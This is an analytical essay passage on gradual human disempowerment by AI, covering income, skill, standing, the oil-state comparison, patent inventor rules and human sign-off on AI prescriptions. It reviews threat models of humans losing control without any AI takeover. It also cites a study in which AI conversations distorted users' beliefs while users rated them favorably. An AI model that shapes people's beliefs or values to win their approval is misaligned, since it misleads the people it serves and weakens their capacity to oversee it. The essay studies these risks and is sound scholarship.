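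Universities can also offer another justification. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, half of which went to two Google DeepMind researchers, as a disorienting moment for academics. They argue that universities shouldn't try to compete with companies at the frontier, and could instead judge the quality of research, keep a record of where knowledge came from, and act as a check on private interests. Professors don't have to make discoveries by their own effort for universities to do any of this, so the fifth premise looks weak for universities. It also looks weak for the Clay Institute, which can offer human understanding as a justification.

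### Where the belief in effort matters most

Of the five institutions, ordinary promotion contests depend most on the belief that effort is rewarded. A patent is enforceable whatever the public thinks of its owner, and patients want a licensed doctor to be competent, however easily the doctor acquired the skill. Prizes and academic credit are more fragile because they consist largely of other people's esteem, but that esteem has always gone to achievement, including lucky achievement. A promotion contest works only if employees think their effort can affect the result. They also have to work with the winner afterwards, and can make that difficult if they think the winner cheated.

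The highest salaries are an exception, since they have survived decades of public disapproval. Employees below that level can withhold effort or leave, and no court will force them to compete.

However, an employee may stop competing because she thinks her chances are now too small, even if she still considers the contest legitimate. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could ask people with nothing at stake, such as employees of another firm, to judge the legitimacy of a promotion that someone won with a report written by AI. One group would learn that auditors had confirmed every figure in the report, another that the winner had spent weeks directing the AI and correcting its mistakes, and a third that she could have written the report without it.

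If people object because the reward no longer follows effort, the weeks of work should restore their approval, but the audit should not. Lovén's argument implies that the audit would help most. If people worry about lost expertise, as Hartzog and Silbey suggest, hearing that she could have managed alone should reassure them.

The judges would also need to be able to reject the contest itself, for example by voting to share the extra pay equally among the candidates, even if that reduced the total. Otherwise, the study would only repeat what the experiments on pay have already found about individual AI users.

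Outside the laboratory, the main difficulty is that AI may also reduce the number of senior posts, and people resent losing their prospects even when the contest is fair. The most informative workplaces are therefore those where AI has taken over much of the work but promotions are as frequent as before and nobody has lost a job. If employees there began to demand seniority pay or equal shares soon after learning how recent winners had done their work, the most plausible explanation would be that they no longer believed that winning depends on effort.

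## Gradual human disempowerment

People could keep accepting patents, promotions and licences while losing influence over the society that grants them. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation they depended on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power.

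### Why it matters to be needed

Their argument, which they first published in January 2025, has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state have served people fairly well, partly because they could not run without them.
2. AI becomes able to do most of what people contributed.
3. Competition pushes companies and governments to let it.
4. People then lose some of their direct control, through votes and purchases, and also the protection that came from being needed.
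5. A loss in one area makes losses in the others more likely.
6. Eventually people can't get their influence back.

An employer who treats workers badly may lose them, but that matters only if the employer needs workers. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it can't ignore them completely. Culture has also depended on people, because ideas that ruined those who held them tended to die out when those people couldn't pass them on. If AI systems write most of the news and stories, a harmful idea can spread without a thriving group of people to pass it on.

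In the fifth step, for example, a company that grows rich from automation can lobby for laws that allow more of it. None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone, since a bank's system may do exactly what the bank wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each system follow its developer's intentions would not be enough, and they say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

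The sixth step needs the most evidence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic way to restore it. Delegation alone doesn't meet this definition. For example, a hospital that hands its scheduling to an AI system can take it back as long as it has the right to cancel and some staff who still know how to do the job.

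### The comparison with oil

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) explain the state's part in gradual disempowerment by comparing income from AI to income from oil. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power.

Suppose a government spends 10 on a child's education and later collects an extra 15 in tax because the adult earns more. It gains 5, even if its ministers don't care about the child. If AI pushes wages down until the extra tax is only 2, the government loses 8. It then keeps funding education only if voters insist, or if ministers care about the child or fear unrest.

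Governments that depend on oil revenue already face something like this choice. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, oil provides about 75 percent of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30 percent in Norway. In 2022, taxes on companies provided an average of 11.5 percent of revenue in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether that share rises towards oil-state levels. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because it won't run out and could also replace the officials and soldiers an oil state still needs.

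The record of oil states is mixed, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in power for decades. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

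The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think the threat of revolt explains why some oil-rich autocrats build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones. They put more hope in the example of Norway, whose oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, but Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. They also cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already quite democratic did not.

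Drago and Laine accept in *The Intelligence Curse* that incentives alone don't determine the outcome, because governments and cultures have "lots of inertia". Competition between AI developers could also leave most of the gains with their customers, so the comparison between AI and oil works best if one or two companies pull far ahead.

### Losing a rationale and losing the need for work

Patents can lose their effort rationale while hospitals still badly need nurses, and they can keep some other rationale after society stops needing human work. If AI ran every laboratory and factory but each new drug still needed trials that cost 80, investors might refuse to pay for the trials without a patent. The patent would then still lead to the drug being developed, even though nobody had worked on it.

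Many people also work outside these institutions. Only about a fifth of American workers hold a licence, and far fewer will ever hold a patent or win a prize. A cleaner on an hourly wage, for example, has no patent, publication or licence, and perhaps no prospect of promotion. A robot could replace her without affecting the case for any of these five institutions.

This is a serious objection to treating the failure of these institutions as a main cause of disempowerment. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would lose influence mostly because nobody needed their labour, whatever happened to patents and prizes. The institutions' failure could still add to the loss by reducing people's income, skill or standing.

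### Income

One way people could lose power is through lost income. When AI does the work, rewards that used to go to workers go to the owners of computing. Most people own little computing, and money brings influence, so they would lose influence along with income.

Patents show how the first premise could come true. In the earlier example, an invention cost 100 and its patent earned 200 over twenty years. If the whole cost was researchers' pay, they received half of the income. Once AI cuts the cost to 5, the patent's owner keeps 195 and the researchers get nothing. Even before AI, the owner was usually a company, because employees generally sign over their inventions. But the company had to share the proceeds with the researchers.

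This transfer happens only if the patent lasts longer than the owner needs to recover the cost. With a half-year patent, the owner would earn 5, enough to cover the cost, and buyers would keep the other 195. So governments cause the transfer to the owners of machines by continuing to grant the reward after its rationale has gone. They could prevent it with shorter protection or a tax on the windfall.

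Wages matter to far more people, and a smaller share of income for labour doesn't always mean lower pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrialised economies it examined, labour's share was above the level that would maximise wages. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers get 60 percent. If AI doubles output and cuts their share to 40 percent, they receive 80 instead of 60.

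Workers are then a third richer, but the owners' income has tripled, from 40 to 120. If political influence takes a fixed sum, such as the cost of running a newspaper or a union, workers can afford more of it than before, but if it depends on outspending the owners, workers have lost influence, because they used to have the higher income and now have the lower. *Resolving the automation paradox* warns that such a change could threaten democratic governments if workers own little capital, and cites Norway as a country that has avoided the problem.

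Wages could also fall outright if AI takes over nearly all work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares policies for when AI is only a tool, when it fully automates some essential tasks, and when it automates all of them. The paper describes it as highly plausible that workers will become poorer relative to the owners of capital and AI. The best evidence so far is the decline in hiring of young Americans for jobs exposed to AI, where base pay has hardly changed. This decline shows that some people are losing a route to higher earnings, but it does not yet show a loss of political influence.

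### Skill

In the skill route to disempowerment, people stop acquiring expertise because they see no reward they could win with it. If society needs that expertise to check AI, people end up approving whatever the AI produces.

Some evidence suggests that skills decline when people use AI. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first while their expertise slowly declined. *Performance Manipulation* cites research in which students' exam scores fell substantially after they adopted AI, possibly because they had it do their homework. But the students still had exams to pass and the specialists still had careers, so they seem to have lost skill because AI did their practice for them, not because they had lost a reward.

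The fall in computer science enrolment fits the skill route more closely, although students may be responding to a lack of jobs. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, suggests that competition with AI could lead people to invest less in learning and leave them with fewer successful people to learn from. He presents this as part of an unlikely worst case.

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a decline in skill that doesn't depend on any prize or licence. When a doctor works through a hard case for her patient's sake, she learns about that patient and, as a by-product, adds a little to what all doctors know. If AI gives her a good answer about the patient, she has less reason to work through the case, so she adds less to that shared knowledge.

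A simplified version shows when this becomes dangerous. Suppose general knowledge stands at 100, a tenth of it goes out of date each year, and people's learning adds 10, so the stock stays level. AI then halves the learning. If people keep adding 5 a year, the stock falls towards 50, where the annual loss is also 5. But general knowledge makes learning more worthwhile, so people may learn less as the stock shrinks. If they add only 5 percent of the remaining stock each year, it shrinks by 5 percent a year, halving roughly every fourteen years without levelling off.

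Acemoglu and colleagues call the second outcome knowledge collapse. It happens only if AI's advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured how sharply people would cut their effort. Curiosity, professional norms or an employer's rules could keep people learning.

Their other objection is that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. That assumption already looks too strong in mathematics, where AI systems have proved new results. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider a version in which AI adds some general knowledge, and in that version the stock of general knowledge falls to a low level instead of to zero.

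The evidence for the model comes mainly from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Compared with similar sites, the number of questions there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. Kallel and El Louadi accept that this fits the model, but programmers may be doing the same thinking in private chats, or using the time they save to work on harder problems.

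*Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) cites studies showing that people who rely heavily on automated advice become worse at spotting its errors. AI can take over some of the checking, which weakens the claim that human expertise is essential. A company can have one developer's system check another's, but someone has to decide which is right when the two disagree.

Society may need relatively few people who can check AI's work. A government could pay them directly, as it pays judges, instead of relying on enough students to train for jobs that no longer exist. Disempowerment through lost skills is therefore probably easier to prevent than disempowerment through lost income, provided that trainees get enough practice without AI to become good at checking it.

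### Standing

Credentials and credit also give people a say in policy. A minister who wants to change the rules on prescriptions has to listen to doctors, partly because they know more and partly because the health service would stop without them. If AI knows as much as doctors and can do their work, both reasons become weaker.

Utah's prescription pilots are a small test of how much influence doctors' credentials give them. When the medical licensing board protested, the state responded publicly and formed a working group with board members, which a group of patients might not have achieved. But the state didn't suspend the first pilot, and it later approved a second. This may be more because the state found the board's arguments weak than because doctors have lost standing.

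Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes a scenario in which officials delegate decisions to AI because human deliberation is slow. With less practice, they lose the expertise and social standing they would need to challenge the system, so they delegate more. Elections still take place, but representatives approve recommendations they can't evaluate. In Sahoo's simulations, it takes 15 to 20 years for human capacity to fall too low to recover, or 25 to 35 years with the usual safeguards. These estimates depend on the equations Sahoo chose, and the paper has no data from real governments.

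Standing is also unevenly distributed. When doctors or professors lose some of theirs, people whom nobody listened to may gain some. Someone who uses an AI system to recover a small debt without a lawyer has more influence over her own affairs than before, even though lawyers as a group have less. When experts lose standing, humans as a whole lose influence only if the decisions those experts used to make pass to systems that nobody else can challenge.

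### What 1.5 million conversations show

Some people already treat AI as an authority. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude using an automated, privacy-preserving tool. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud also worked on the original argument about gradual disempowerment.

They looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Suppose a town is deciding whether to clear a forest. A resident might come to believe, wrongly, that the forest contains no rare species, let the AI decide whether jobs matter more than wildlife, or submit an AI-written comment that doesn't reflect her view.

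The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that could still mean tens of thousands a day. The problems were concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health. Some users asked for complete romantic messages, apparently sent them word for word, and came back for more, and a few later regretted it.

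Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, so it could reflect a change in who sent ratings. Users also rated these cases more favorably than the average conversation, so a developer that trains its models to please users might make the problem worse.

The study offers little evidence about whether people are losing influence over society. Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, so they mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. They also don't count a loss of skill as disempowerment unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. A doctor who forgot how to diagnose patients without AI might not appear in their figures, and neither would a clerk who lost her job. They suggest that if people who let AI shape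 their values outcompete those who don't, more of society's work will reflect values that nobody chose, but they haven't tested this.

### Ownership, votes and law

People could keep control without working if they own the machines. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls rough notes, Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages. He argues that if AI systems can't own property, all the income they produce goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn money, governments can tax that income at more than 50 percent and give the proceeds to people.

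Davidson expects this to concentrate power among a few people. He guesses that all humans losing power even though AI does what its developers intend is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That might not reassure someone who owns nothing. For Carvalho, the question is also "who controls those who control the AI".

Defenders of the original argument reply that ownership means little unless a government enforces it. Someone who lives entirely on dividends can't rebuild her savings from wages if she loses them. People can also own something in name only. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend it. Critics of this comparison point out that English kings didn't lose their power unnoticed. One was executed and another deposed, which suggests that owners who saw they were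 losing control would fight to keep it.

Voting is a second protection. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of corporation, the A-corp, that would make it possible to hold AI agents liable. It concedes that A-corps might accumulate a large part of the economy, but argues that people will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI. *What is Work For?* (2026) reviews political theories predicting that workers who lose out to technology will demand more public spending and support parties that favour redistribution.

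Governments are more likely to comply with a law passed while they still need their citizens' taxes than with one citizens ask for afterwards, which is why *Token Taxes* proposes taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to care. Norway's history supports this, because it was a democracy before it had oil. Another precedent is less reassuring. Carvalho argues that rich countries built their welfare states partly to prevent revolution. If he is right, voters got what they wanted because they could also cause trouble in other ways, some of which AI might remove.

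### Advice from AI

Davidson also argues that AI could warn people. If developers can build truthful and highly capable assistants, a president or chief executive could ask one where a policy will lead and change course. Because disempowerment is gradual, people would have time to understand it and respond, whereas a sudden takeover might give them none.

One reply is that the important systems would serve institutions. A ministry's AI system would probably pursue the ministry's goals, which may differ from those of the minister or the public. Good advice also helps only if it reaches people who are free to act on it. Governments have had clear scientific warnings about climate change for decades and have still done too little.

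Competition makes this harder. Imagine two companies that each ask AI to make them as powerful as possible, but one insists that its managers stay in charge. If that condition slows it down, the company whose managers gave up control may win. Davidson answers that a few governments and companies lead in AI, so they could agree on limits, and that their leaders have strong selfish reasons not to make themselves powerless. This is persuasive about leaders but less reassuring for everyone else. An AI assistant can tell a laid-off clerk that she is losing influence, but it can't give her bargaining power.

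*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI, much as a taxi passenger can choose the destination without driving. The passenger still needs to be able to name the destination, notice a wrong turn and get out, and people need skill and standing for the last two.

### The inventor rule as a safeguard

Some existing laws require a human inventor, author or signatory, which keeps people legally necessary after AI can do the work without them. Such rules could slow disempowerment even if they can no longer be justified as a way to reward effort. But they could also undermine an institution's legitimacy, because people can see that the named person did very little.

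Suppose a fully automated company finds a drug. The patent would earn 200 and costs total 85, so the company stands to gain 115. The law requires a human inventor, so the company needs a chemist who can truthfully claim to have conceived the drug. If only one chemist could do that, she could ask for most of the 115, but if a thousand could, they would undercut each other until the fee was little more than an afternoon's pay.

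The rule that an inventor must be a person guarantees someone a place in the process but not much of the income. It doesn't give her much control either, because she would sign the patent over to the company. The rule could still help preserve skill if patent offices checked that the inventor understood the invention. But the US patent office presumes that the names on an application are correct, so in practice a company may need only someone willing to be named.

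Patents depend on people believing that the patent office follows proper rules, and a register full of people who are inventors in name only would damage that belief. If the law let companies name an AI system as the inventor, the register would be accurate and patents might be easier to defend. But an automated company could then build up patents without involving any person. This would reduce human influence, though probably only slightly while people own the companies.

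The loss would be larger if AI systems could own property. Under the present rule, an A-corp controlled by AI agents would have to find a human inventor, but it could bargain her fee down to almost nothing. Requiring that people own the patent, or receive a fixed share of its income, would protect people much better. The law would also no longer have to treat a person as the inventor when an AI had the idea. A few people could still own most of the patents, so a government that wanted to spread influence would still have to tax the patents or put some of them in a public fund.

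### Sign-off as a safeguard

Unlike the named inventor, a licensed doctor who signs prescriptions has the power to refuse. In the earlier example, the AI service was expected to cause harm of 50, and a check that cost 10 was worthwhile if it prevented more than a fifth of that harm. A doctor who approves everything prevents none of it, so her signature still costs 10 but preserves only nominal human control.

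A slower check might cost 30 and prevent 60 percent of the harm, which is also 30, so it only breaks even on safety grounds. If society places any value on having people who could run the service without AI, or stop it, the slower check is worth paying for. The case for human influence is therefore strongest for reviews whose safety benefits nearly cover their cost, and weakest for the quick signatures that companies would prefer.

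Sahoo proposes something similar for governments. Important decisions would require human deliberation even where AI is better at making them, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never do it. He accepts that this is inefficient but considers it necessary for people to remain able to govern.

For routine prescriptions, a cheaper way to keep the skill may be to have a doctor decide one request in ten before seeing the AI's answer. At 30 for each full decision, that would add an average of 3 per request, compared with 10 for a signature on every one. It would give her regular practice and give the state an independent measure of how often the system is wrong. The other nine would go through unchecked, so this would suit acne cream but not blood thinners.

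Abolishing sign-off altogether would make treatment cheaper, and patients might accept licensing more readily if it no longer raised the price of simple care. But doctors who could take over from the system would retire without replacements. By Sienicki and Sienicki's test, losing those doctors is more worrying than losing a legal right, because a legislature can restore the right in a week, while training new doctors would take a decade or more.

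Keeping human sign-off need not reduce legitimacy if its purpose is clear. People accept juries largely because they think ordinary citizens should help decide whom the state punishes, even though courts don't choose jurors for their skill or expect the small daily payment to make them try harder. A legislature could defend human sign-off in the same way for decisions such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital, where many people would want a person to be able to say no.

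That argument would be much harder to make for renewing a skin cream prescription, and doctors who tried would appear to be protecting their fees. If patients learned that most signatures were automatic, they might support abolishing all of them, including those of the doctors who do catch errors.
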